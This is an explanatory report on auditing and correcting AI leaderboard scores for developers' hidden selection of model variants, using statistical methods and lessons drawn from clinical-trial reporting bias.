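$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_i + u_i + e_i$$

Here Y_i is the effect that study i found, s_i is its standard error, u_i represents real differences between studies, and e_i is chance error. If small and large studies find similar effects on average, the slope β₁ will be close to zero. A positive slope means that less precise studies report larger effects. Some papers describe a test of the intercept instead, because dividing the equation by s_i turns β₁ into the intercept.

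A slope is evidence of publication bias only if there is no other reason to expect a link between effect size and standard error, as *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis of 120 psychology studies, explains. A model ranking does not meet this condition, because new models are usually better and also have fewer votes, and so larger standard errors. Arena reports that the average score of the top five models on the text ranking rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500.

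Suppose a ranking's older models average 1400 points with 50,000 votes each, and its newer models average 1500 with 3,000 votes each. The standard errors are about 1.6 and 6.3 points, so ordinary progress would produce an Egger's slope of about 21 even without any selection. If every developer had picked the best of 27 equally good variants, scores would be inflated by 2.0 standard errors, which would add only 2.0 to the slope, about a tenth of the effect of progress.

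Adding each model's release date to the regression would remove part of the trend, but models from the same month can still differ in quality by tens of points. Vote counts can also depend directly on quality, because Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force that April, allowed the operators to show new or leading models more often.

### Tests built on a significance threshold

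Academic journals have long preferred statistically significant results, usually those with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Researchers use several tests to check published results for signs of the journals' preference.

Ioannidis and Trikalinos proposed a test for selective reporting in *An Exploratory Test for an Excess of Significant Findings* (2007). The analyst estimates the true effect, calculates each study's chance of reaching significance given its size, and adds up these chances to get the expected number of significant results. If ten trials each had a 40% chance, about four should succeed. Nine or more would succeed only 0.17% of the time, so if nine successes are reported, some failures are probably missing. The test's weak point is the estimate of the true effect, which the analyst often has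 to take from the same literature being tested.

The p-curve, from Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons's *P-Curve* (2014), uses only the significant results. If there is no real effect, p-values below 0.05 are spread evenly, so one fifth of them fall below 0.01. If there is a real effect that each study had an 80% chance of detecting, about 74% of the significant p-values fall below 0.01. A flat curve suggests that the published successes were chance results selected from many attempts. A cluster just below 0.05 suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results became significant.

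Gerber and Malhotra's caliper test, from *Do Statistical Reporting Standards Affect What Is Published?* (2008), compares the number of results just above the threshold for statistical significance with the number just below it. In a narrow enough band, the two numbers should be about equal if results aren't selected for significance. If the band contains 40 results, chance alone would put 30 or more on the significant side about 0.1% of the time.

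All of these tests need a set of results that a threshold has filtered, but Arena publishes a released model's score whether or not the model is significantly better than its neighbours. An auditor could calculate a p-value for each gap between neighbours, but few gaps are significant. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, did this for 394 pairs of neighbours on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and only three reached significance. Three p-values are too few for a p-curve or a caliper test. The usual expected count for the excess-significance test doesn't apply either. About 20 of 394 pairs of equally good models would reach significance by chance at the 5% level if the pairs were picked in advance, but sorting a ranking puts models with similar scores next to each other.

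First place is a poor substitute for the significance threshold in tests for selection. On SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose 13 times in 2025, and Xu and colleagues found that seven of those rises were smaller than their estimate of the luck in the leading score. That is a good reason to doubt individual records, but an excess-significance test cannot use it, because a list of records contains only successes. An auditor could also run a caliper test, which checks whether more new models land just above the leader's score than just below it. But a developer that honestly waits until its model is better than the leader would produce the same pattern as one that waits for a lucky score.

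### Comparing a registry with what was published

The most direct way to detect selection is to look up the results of registered studies and see which are missing. This requires no statistics, and investigators have used it to find many unpublished medical trials. The registry has to be complete and has to exist before the results do.

Leaderboards rarely have anything similar. *MetaLead* (2026), which introduces a dataset with fuller records, reports that all earlier leaderboard datasets include only the best-performing results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines the same gap in AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. To detect whether a system had tried several methods and reported only the best, the researchers gave their classifier the system's code and execution logs as well as the final paper.

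The Arena operators' private log could serve as the registry. The labels that Singh and colleagues recorded are a partial substitute, but they don't include scores.

### Comparing votes before and after release

An auditor can fit one score to the votes from the private test and another to fresh votes cast after the public release. If luck raised the first score, the second should be lower. The test statistic is the drop divided by its standard error:

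$$z = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{before}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{after}}^2}}$$

Suppose a developer chose the highest-scoring of 27 equally strong variants after 3,000 votes each. The chosen variant's early score will be about 12.7 points too high on average. If it then receives 3,000 fresh votes, the early and later scores each have a standard error of 6.3 points, and their difference has a standard error of about 9.0. The expected z is therefore 1.4, below the 1.64 required by a one-sided test at the 5% level. For a single model, the test would detect the selection only about 40% of the time.

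Collecting more fresh votes would raise the expected z for one model only a little, to at most 2.0, because the noise in the early votes remains. Testing more models helps much more. If ten developers had each selected in this way, the average drop would still be 12.7 points, but its standard error would be 2.8 and the expected z about 4.5.

Those figures are for variants with equal true scores, which is when luck adds the most to the winner's score. If the true scores instead have a standard deviation of 15 points, luck adds only 4.9 points. The expected z with ten models is then 1.7, and an auditor would need about 20 models for an 80% chance of detecting the selection.

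The size of the drop is a poor guide to how many variants a developer tested. An average drop of 12.7 points across ten models has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 18 points, which is compatible with anything from about 5 to about 300 equal variants per model.

#### Other reasons for a drop

The test is valid only if the model stays the same. It would be invalid for Llama 4 Maverick, because the downloadable version was not the one Arena had ranked. Changes to the site can also affect a score. In May 2025, a new interface began letting visitors continue a conversation with another pair of models after voting. About 30% of the votes that LMArena (2025) analysed came from these later rounds, and including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. If Google had tested a single Gemini variant before the change and released it afterwards,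 its score might have dropped without any selection.

A year later, Arena began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog*, these comparisons tend to involve longer and harder prompts, and Arena added votes from them going back to March 2026. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that voters also became harder to please over time. That would distort the test only if stricter voters penalised some models more than others.

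The choice of opponents can also affect a model's score, because the Bradley-Terry model does not fit every pairing equally well. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. A model that faces its own predecessors more often after release than in private testing could therefore gain or lose points. The effect is probably small, since correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

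An auditor can deal with many of these problems by using control models that were already public in both periods. If the controls fell by 4 points on average and the privately tested models by 15, 11 points of the drop remain to be explained. The auditor should fit scores for both periods with the same opponents and the same fixed point on the scale. LMArena's analysis, for example, held the older model Mixtral-8x7B at 1114. The auditor can check the method by splitting the controls' votes at arbitrary dates, which should produce no average drop.

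#### Which votes are public

Arena's public data are not enough for the full test. LMArena's 2025 dataset contains about 140,000 conversations from 17 April to 25 July, but its list of key fields does not include the date of each vote. Earlier datasets left out private battles. The operators published battles of the experimental Maverick, but no matching votes exist from after the release because Meta released a different model.

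The best public substitute is Arena's history of its published leaderboards, which gives scores by publication date. Outsiders can use the "preliminary" label, which Arena introduced in September 2025, to tell which models to include. However, a published score may combine old and new votes, which makes a change look smaller than it is. If a model's score fell from 1500 after 3,000 votes to 1494 after 6,000, the new votes alone must have averaged about 1488, a drop of about 12 points rather than 6.

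Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after test of selection on Arena. Arena could run one because it can separate votes by date. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena's operators claim in *Feedback on Figure 7* that new votes soon remove the bias, but they give no before-and-after scores there to support this.

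### How many hidden variants a lead could survive

An auditor who cannot find out what was hidden can instead calculate how much hidden testing it would take to overturn the published result. Rosenthal introduced this idea for psychology in *The "File Drawer Problem" and Tolerance for Null Results* (1979). He imagined that researchers publish their successes and leave their failures in a drawer, and calculated how many unpublished failures would cancel the published evidence.

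Each published study has a z value, its effect divided by its standard error. One way to combine k studies is to add up their z values and divide by √k. Hidden studies with an average z of zero add nothing to the sum but increase the number of studies. The number needed to bring the combined result down to the 5% threshold of 1.645 is

$$X = \frac{\left(\sum z_i\right)^2}{1.645^2} - k$$

For ten studies with a z of 1.5 each, the sum is 15 and X is about 73. Rosenthal suggested treating a result as robust if X exceeds 5k + 10, which is 60 here. This calculation can overstate robustness. If researchers publish only the lucky results of an ineffective treatment, the unpublished results will average below zero, and fewer than 73 of them would be enough to make the combined result non-significant.

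Rosenthal's number doesn't apply directly to a leaderboard. His hidden studies all test the same effect, so pooling them makes sense, but a developer's hidden variants are different models. Yang and Chen therefore calculate a different number. Suppose a developer privately tests k variants and submits the best, which then leads a rival's model by some margin. Their number is the largest k for which that lead is still good evidence that at least one of the variants is truly better than the rival.

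#### The calculation

How much a developer can gain by testing many variants and publishing the best score depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. If 27 variants passed and failed exactly the same questions on a fixed benchmark, testing all of them would give the developer no more chances of a lucky score than testing one.

Yang and Chen assume the case in which luck is most likely to produce a lead, where every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The chance that the best variant then leads by at least z standard errors is

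$$P_k(z) = \mathbb{E}_H\!\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z - \sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\right], \qquad r = 1 - \frac{1-\rho_w}{2(1-\rho_b)}$$

H is luck that affects all the variants' leads, such as a bad result for the rival. For any H, the term with the exponent k is the chance that all k leads stay below z. Subtracting it from one gives the chance that at least one lead reaches z, and the formula averages this over all values of H. ρ_w is the correlation between two variants' scores, ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's, and r is the resulting correlation between two variants' leads.

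An auditor can estimate ρ_b from public results but cannot observe ρ_w, because the other variants are private. Yang and Chen therefore produce a curve that gives, for each assumed minimum value of ρ_w, the largest k for which P_k(z) is at most 5%. The assumed value has to be a minimum because even one unusual variant among many near-copies gives the developer another real chance of a lucky score.

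#### One curve, step by step

Their main example is the top model in the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models by their average on six fixed benchmarks. That model led the next model from another developer by 2.61 standard errors. A single model with no real advantage would lead by that much about 0.45% of the time. Eleven independent attempts would raise the chance to almost 5%, so without any assumption about correlation, the lead remains significant at the 5% level for up to 11 variants. If the variants' scores are correlated, the lead remains significant for more variants, as the middle column shows.

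| Assumed minimum correlation between variants | Variants the lead survives | With allowance for estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The right-hand column is stricter. The auditor has to estimate the lead's standard error and ρ_b from the winner's own results, which selection may also have distorted.

If the developer had tested 27 variants, the number Singh and colleagues counted for Meta, the lead would survive only with a minimum correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 on the stricter calculation. Yang and Chen measured 12 public families of related models, and the least similar pair in each had a correlation between 0.57 and 0.79. The lead would therefore be good evidence if the developer had tried five variants, but probably not if it had tried 27, and the curve cannot show how many it tried.

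The correlation must also be calculated for the score that the leaderboard uses. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks. The typical correlation was about 0.90 when all the questions were pooled. But a leaderboard that averages benchmarks equally gives a small, noisier benchmark as much weight as a large one. The smaller benchmark, GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, contributed 91% of the variance in the equally weighted score, and the variants often differed on it. The correlation for that score was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers varied which subjects the larger benchmark, MMLU, covered instead of which individual questions it contained. An auditor who used 0.90 without checking could greatly overstate how much hidden testing a lead would survive.

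#### The audit of 394 claims

The 394 claims in the audit are the gaps between neighbouring models from different developers on that leaderboard. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors, and 391 of the leads lacked statistical support even before Yang and Chen made any correction for hidden variants. The higher-ranked models may still have been better, but there were too few questions to tell.

Hidden selection is a secondary problem for most of these claims, because only three passed even the uncorrected test. It mattered for those three. The top model's lead was no longer supported with 20 or more variants if the minimum correlation was 0.56, and the third-placed model's lead was no longer supported with three variants. The second-placed model was so similar to its rival that the correlation method did not apply at 0.56, but its lead survived a simpler correction for 27 tests that is valid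 at any correlation. On the leaderboard's second version, one lead of 3.01 standard errors survived every main correction.

In an appendix, Yang and Chen apply the method to 135,632 public Arena battles between 52 models. Scores of models from the same developer had correlations of −0.05 to −0.02, close to zero after allowing for the way the scores are calculated. This lack of correlation makes hidden variants more of a problem on Arena than on a fixed benchmark. It also makes shared errors a less likely reason why the operators' 11-point estimate of the bias was lower than the formula's.

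Most gaps near the top were between 0.04 and 1.4 standard errors. First place led by 2.47 standard errors, enough to pass the uncorrected test. By Yang and Chen's critical values, that lead would also pass a test corrected for ten hidden variants with uncorrelated scores, but not one corrected for 27. The runner-up was a version of the same model from the same developer, so the gap was not a lead over a competitor. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten, with a lead of only 1.0 standard errors.

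The method has other limits. Its guarantee holds only for a fixed set of variants, so it doesn't cover a developer that uses each result to build the next variant. A lead that survives shows that at least one variant beats the rival, but that variant may not be the one the developer submitted. The correlations come from public fine-tunes of open models, and leading companies' private variants may be more similar to one another than those fine-tunes are, or less similar. Yang and Chen had no complete list of any developer's candidates, so all their conclusions are conditional.

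### An audit checklist

An auditor who wants to check a published lead can work in this order, starting with the problems that are easiest to establish.

1. Confirm that the ranked model is the one people can use. If it isn't, the score does not apply to the released model, and the later steps are unnecessary.
2. Save the scores, intervals, vote counts and date, and write down the exact claim, including the rival. Note whether the score is still preliminary.
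3. Test the lead without any correction. In the late-2026 snapshot, the 4-point gap between the top two Arena models has a standard error of 5.7, which gives a z of 0.7. Also check how far the result depends on a few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), removing 2 of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the top model.
4. Ask the developer and the operator how many variants they tested, when they fixed the list and how they chose the winner. Compare the answer with any labels that outsiders recorded.
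5. If dated votes are available, run the before-and-after test with control models. Pool several releases where possible, since one model rarely gives a clear answer.
6. If they are not, calculate how many hidden variants the lead could survive. State the correlation assumed, and use zero for Arena unless there is evidence for a higher value.

No result from this list proves that a developer acted dishonestly, and public data alone cannot prove that a developer didn't report scores selectively. The table gives the conclusions the evidence can support.

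| Finding | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The ranked and released models differ | The score does not describe the released model |
| The lead is too small even without correction | The order of the two models is unresolved |
| Scores fell more on fresh votes than the controls' scores did | The early scores were probably selected; the number of variants remains unknown |
| Scores did not fall measurably | Selection had no detectable effect; with 3,000 votes before and after, one model's drop would have to be about 22 points for an 80% chance of detection |
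| The lead survives up to k hidden variants | The evidence holds if the developer tested no more than k and the assumed correlation is right |
| There are no dated votes, no count of variants and no basis for assuming one | The audit cannot determine whether selection explains the lead |

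## Correcting a score that was chosen because it was high

How well anyone can correct a selected score depends on the data they have. Arena's operators can collect new votes. If a developer discloses all its variants, readers can see how widely the scores varied. Most outsiders have only the public ranking, which allows only the weakest correction.

The right correction also depends on what the corrected score should estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments in experiments, separates three quantities. In the earlier example of 27 variants, with a true spread of 15 points and 3,000 votes each, the winner's observed score exceeds its own true score by 4.9 points on average, which the paper calls the selected winner's curse. The winner isn't always the best variant, and its true score is on average 2.4 points below the best one's, a shortfall known as regret.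 The observed score therefore exceeds the best variant's true score by only 2.5 points on average, which is the global winner's curse. Someone deciding whether to use the released model needs that model's true score, so the rest of this section deals with the 4.9-point gap.

### Dropping the votes used for choosing

A score based only on fresh votes has no bias from choosing the variant. If the operator pools them with the old votes, part of the bias remains:

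$$\text{bias left} \approx \text{original bias} \times \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each and releases the highest scorer. Its score will be about 22 points too high on average. After 3,000 fresh votes, the old votes make up a quarter of the total, so the pooled score is still about 5.5 points too high. Dropping the old votes removes the bias. If they are kept, it takes about 21,000 fresh votes to bring the bias below one point. Arena labels a score "preliminary" when it has few fresh votes, but a score that includes the old votes is still somewhat biased after the label is removed.

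Keeping the old votes reduces noise, but in this example not by enough to make up for the bias. The typical (root-mean-square) error is about 7.4 points for the pooled score and 6.3 for the fresh votes alone. With only two variants, the pooled score is more accurate, with an error of 5.5 points, and it stays more accurate for up to seven equal variants. But pooling would still give a developer that tested seven variants an advantage over one that tested a single model, so an operator who wants a fair ranking should drop the old votes even then.

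### Splitting the data

An operator can get the same protection without waiting for new votes by randomly splitting the existing ones into two parts. The developer uses one part to choose a variant, and the operator publishes that variant's score from the other. Statisticians call this sample splitting. On a fixed benchmark, the operator splits the questions instead.

Splitting the votes makes the published score less precise. If the operator holds back half of 3,000 votes, the score's standard error rises from 6.3 to 9.0 points. The developer also chooses less well, so with 27 variants and a true spread of 15 points, its average real gain falls from 27.6 points to about 25.7. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, give this poorer choice as a reason to look for methods that use all the data for both selection and estimation.

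The developer must choose a variant before seeing the held-back results. If it looks at them and then switches to another variant, those results have become part of the selection.

### When the developer discloses every variant

Readers who know every variant's score and vote count can estimate how much of the variation is luck. Shrinkage uses that estimate to pull each score toward the family's average:

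$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{family average} + \hat{\lambda}\,(\text{score} - \text{family average})$$

Here λ̂ is an estimate of the reliability λ from the earlier calculation, the share of the variance that comes from real quality. The table applies the formula to five invented variants with 1,000 votes each.

| Variant | Observed score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1463 | 1454 |
| B | 1448 | 1445 |
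| C | 1441 | 1441 |
| D | 1431 | 1435 |
| E | 1417 | 1426 |
| Average | 1440 | 1440 |

The observed scores have a variance of 301. At 1,000 votes, noise should account for about 120 of that, which leaves 181 for quality and makes λ̂ about 0.6. Variant A scored 23 points above the average, so its estimated lead is 60% of that, or 14 points, and the other 9 are estimated luck. The order stays the same because every variant has the same number of votes. If A had fewer votes, its score would have to shrink more, and A could lose first place.

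Five variants give only a rough estimate of λ. A 95% interval for the total variance runs from about 108 to 2,490, which is compatible with any reliability from 0 to 0.95. Shrinkage also assumes that the variants follow a rough bell curve around a common average. If four variants are routine and the fifth is a real breakthrough, shrinkage will reduce the fifth's lead too much.

The size of the correction also depends on which group's average is used. Shrinking each model's score toward the average of a whole leaderboard changes it much less than shrinking it toward the average of a narrower group, because the large gaps between strong and weak models make nearly all the variation look real. The leading models may still be so close together that luck determines their order.

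#### Intervals that allow for the choice

Shrinkage corrects the score, but the interval also needs correcting. The simplest way is to widen all the variants' intervals until, 95% of the time, every one of them contains its true score. The winner's interval is then valid whichever variant wins. For five independent variants at 1,000 votes, the half-width rises from 21.5 points to 28, so A's interval runs from 1435 to 1491. With 27 variants, the half-width would be about 34. The interval is still centred on the inflated score, so its midpoint isn't the best estimate.

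Joint intervals are wider than necessary if some variants never had a realistic chance of winning. The "zoom correction" of Zrnic and Fithian reduces the excess width by allowing only for the variants that could have been close competitors at each possible value of the winner's true score. The result approaches the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead and equals the joint interval when all the variants are close. All five variants in the table count as close, so A's interval would still be 1435 to 1491. The method also works when the errors are correlated in an unknown way, though the intervals are then wider.

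Conditional inference takes A's win as given. To win, A had to score above B's 1448, so the calculation treats A's score as a draw from a bell curve with everything below 1448 cut off. The 95% interval contains the true scores for which 1463 would not be unusually high or low on the remaining part of the curve. It runs from about 1430 to 1484, slightly narrower than the joint interval and lower at both ends.

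This method works badly when the top two scores are close. If B had scored 1461 instead, A's interval would run from about 1240 to 1478, which is too wide to be useful. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains why. To reject at the 10% level the hypothesis that the winner has no real effect, the conditional test typically requires the winner's p-value to be less than a tenth of the next smallest. Two nearly equal results can't meet that condition, however strong both are.

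Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's *Inference on Winners* (2024) offers a compromise, a hybrid method that first builds joint intervals and then makes the conditional calculation on the assumption that the winner's true score lies inside its joint interval. This prevents extremely wide intervals. Zrnic and Fithian point out that the hybrid still needs normally distributed errors with a known or estimable covariance, and that its interval never quite matches the ordinary one when one candidate is clearly ahead.

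### When only the public ranking is available

Even if every developer tested only one model, luck would still tend to inflate the leader's score. Xu and colleagues estimate this effect with a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing data. They need to know which questions each model got right, not just its total score. For SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 models, the procedure is as follows.

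1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Score all 173 models on those tasks and find the new leader.
3. Subtract that leader's score on the original 500 tasks from its score in the draw. The difference is its luck in that draw.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a sample of 268 tasks is noisier than the full benchmark.
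6. Subtract the result from the published leader's score.

Each draw uses the same tasks for every model, so the method accounts for models' tendency to fail the same ones. The draws contain fewer than 500 tasks because the published gaps between models already include some luck. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws 500, treats those gaps as entirely real and underestimates the bias when models are nearly tied. Xu and colleagues set the draw size to the number of tasks raised to the power of 0.9.

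This procedure produced the 0.9-point estimate given earlier, which lowers the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The estimate averages the adjustments for first and second place because the two systems share those places. The order is also uncertain, since the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the same draws and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%.

#### How well the bootstrap works

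Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. They picked the leader and calculated the correction on one half, then scored the same model on the other. The correction reduced the leader's average error from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. Both errors are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks, which have twice as many tasks.

The results varied between benchmarks. On the airline tasks of Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, the leader's score was 4.35 points too high and the method subtracted 5.94. On LiveBench's instruction-following questions, the leader's score was 7.83 points too high and the method subtracted only 4.61. Each of these benchmarks has just 50 tasks.

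They also ran a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew the true scores. The table gives the results for the leader in percentage points.

| Correction | Average bias left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with smaller draws | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Sample splitting, rescaled to the full benchmark | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Shrinkage based on all 173 models | 1.10 | 1.75 |

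Sample splitting left the least bias, but its corrections varied more from one simulated benchmark to the next, so the bootstrap was slightly more accurate overall. None of the methods brought the typical error below 1.5 points. They remove the bias that comes from choosing a high score, but the chance error in any single score remains.

The bootstrap tends to overcorrect a clear leader. In a simulation with two models 10 points apart, the better one almost always won and the true bias was about 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. Smaller bootstrap draws would raise the adjustment for first place on SWE-bench Verified from 1.12 points (before averaging over the tie) to as much as 1.91, so the published correction is conservative. The 14 benchmarks don't include Arena, where the procedure would need adapting because each vote compares only two models.

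#### What hidden variants do to the correction

The bootstrap can't account for hidden variants, which can leave a large bias. Suppose two developers each test 27 variants in private, all 54 are equally good, and each developer publishes its highest-scoring one. The leader's score will then be about 2.3 standard errors too high on average. The public list shows only two models, and picking the higher-scoring of two equally good models inflates the score by an average of only 0.56 standard errors. Even a perfect correction for the visible entries would therefore leave about 1.7 standard errors of bias, or roughly 11 points on Arena at 3,000 votes.

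A reader could therefore mistake a corrected score for an unbiased one. Public data can't supply the missing part of the correction, but Yang and Chen's sensitivity curves show how many hidden variants there could be before a lead disappears.

### When each variant builds on earlier scores

The discussion so far assumes that the developer fixed the list of variants before anyone saw a score. In practice, a developer may look at the first results, change its model and test again. If it reuses the same questions, the luck from each round can accumulate in later versions.

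Correcting for the number of submissions can leave much of the inflation in place when someone uses earlier scores to build a later submission. As an extreme case, suppose someone submits 101 files of random answers to a benchmark of 500 yes-or-no questions. The best file will score about 55.6% on average. If they then reverse every answer in the files that scored below 50% and build a new file from the majority answer to each question, the new file will score about 64% on the same questions, but it would still get only 50% on new ones. A correction for picking the best of 102 files would remove less than 6 of those 14 extra points.

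Shrinkage and the bootstrap fail here because they treat the set of variants as fixed. The 102nd file exists only because of how the first 101 scored on these particular questions, and resampling the questions can't recreate the files that would have been made if those scores had been different. Shrinking toward the family average also works poorly if later variants really are better than earlier ones.

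*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for reporting results after this kind of search. The paper studies automatic tuning, in which software tries many prompts for one model and keeps the promising ones. After tuning ends, the evaluator freezes the shortlist of prompts and takes a set of questions that the tuner never used. The evaluator uses half of these questions to weight the prompts, giving higher-scoring prompts more weight, and the other half to measure the weighted average performance. The evaluator repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results. The reported interval accounts for uncertainty in both the choice of weights and the measurement.

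In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 questions, the highest score was 4.29 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 49.3% of the time. Intervals based on SIREN contained the true value about 95% of the time.

The tests with real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. Their reference value was the expected score of SIREN's own weighted mixture of prompts. Depending on the subject and tuning method, the highest score on the evaluation questions was 1.0 to 3.1 points above this reference on average, while SIREN was within 0.2 points of it. At the setting they used, a prompt scoring 40% gets a weight of 52.5% and one scoring 30% gets 47.5%, so the mixture is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A good prompt should beat that average even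 without luck.

An appendix instead compares each method with its own target, and the average error is 0.22 points for reporting the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the apparent bias in the main comparison therefore arose because the two methods estimate different quantities. A developer that will release only its best variant needs that variant's score, which SIREN at this setting does not estimate.

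Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work. The easiest part of their approach to apply to Arena is freezing the candidates and then testing them on data that was not used to build them. If the developer sees that result and resumes tuning, they need new data for the next report. Fresh votes on the final variant are valid however the developer arrived at it.

### Which correction to use

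| Situation | Method | Bias left over |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh votes exist for the chosen variant | Use the fresh votes alone | None from choosing the variant; whichever model then ranks first still owes something to luck |
| The operator pools old and fresh votes | Subtract the old votes' share of the bias, if anyone can estimate it | Without that step, 5.5 of the original 22 points in the example |
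| No new data, but the operator can hold some back | Sample splitting | None from choosing the variant; the score is less precise |
| The developer discloses every variant's score and vote count | Shrinkage for the score; joint, zoom or hybrid intervals | Small on average if the variants are similar; an exceptional one loses too much |
| Question-level results for the public entries only | Bootstrap | All the bias from hidden variants, plus some error in the correction itself |
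| Variants built in response to earlier scores | Freeze the candidates, then use unused questions or fresh votes | None for a variant fixed before the new test; the bias returns if tuning resumes on the same data |
| Published scores only, with an unknown number of hidden variants | No reliable correction; report a sensitivity curve | Unknown |

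## Which remedies for reporting bias worked in clinical trials

No statistical method can recover a test that nobody knows about. Medical researchers had this problem with unpublished trials, and since about 2000 they have also tried to stop results from going missing. Journals and governments began to require researchers to register trials in advance, and the United States made posting results compulsory for many trials. Independent researchers checked published articles against the registrations. Some journals also began to accept studies before anyone knew the results. Some of these remedies have worked much better than others.

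### How researchers measured the bias

Measuring reporting bias requires a source that contains the missing results. For drugs sold in the United States, that source is the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company seeking approval for a new drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, and the agency receives the plans before the trials begin.

For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and searched for matching journal articles. A follow-up with the same main title (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) did the same for 30 trials of four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Both studies counted a trial as positive if the FDA judged the drug clearly better than placebo on the trial's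 main outcome.

| FDA's verdict and what the journals showed | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Positive, not published | 1 | 0 |
| Negative or questionable, published as such | 3 | 7 |
| Negative or questionable, published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| Negative or questionable, not published | 22 | 6 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials of the older drugs, and 48 of those 51 (94%) looked positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals, where the average difference between drug and placebo was 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or editors had rejected them.

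Reporting was better for the newer drugs. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs by the follow-up's slightly different count. The inflation fell from 0.10 standard deviations to 0.05. But the newer drugs also had a smaller effect in the FDA's data (0.24), so the relative inflation fell less, from 32% to about 21%. There was almost no inflation when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

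The improvement varied by drug. Journals accurately reported all five negative trials of the two drugs approved in 2013, but only two of the ten negative trials of the other two drugs. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished.

A regulator's file can reveal missing trials, but finding changes within a published trial requires its protocol, the plan researchers write beforehand. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan et al., 2004) compared protocols with published articles for 102 trials that ethics committees in two Danish districts had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 62% of the trials, the articles had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the main measure by which the researchers had planned to judge the treatment. Statistically significant efficacy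 results had 2.4 times higher odds of being fully reported than nonsignificant ones, and harms were reported less completely than efficacy results.

Chan and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who had run the trials, and 42 of the 49 who responded denied having any unreported outcomes, despite clear evidence to the contrary. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* describes a similar survey, in which researchers' most common reasons for omitting efficacy outcomes included lack of space and lack of statistical significance. Because such denials can be false, anyone who asks an AI developer how many variants it tested should also ask for records.

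### Registering trials in advance

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it until many of the major medical journals made registration a condition of publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced the rule in 2004, and from 2005 researchers had to register a trial by the time they enrolled the first patient. The registration rate rose by 73% within five months, according to Turner and colleagues (2022).

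The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 then made registration a legal requirement for many drug and device trials in the United States. Researchers must register a trial no later than 21 days after the first participant enrols. The entry must name the primary outcomes but doesn't need a complete plan for analysing them. Researchers can edit the entry later, and the registry keeps the earlier versions.

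#### Heart and lung trials before and after 2000

There is evidence that registering trials helps, though more registrations do not necessarily mean less bias. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

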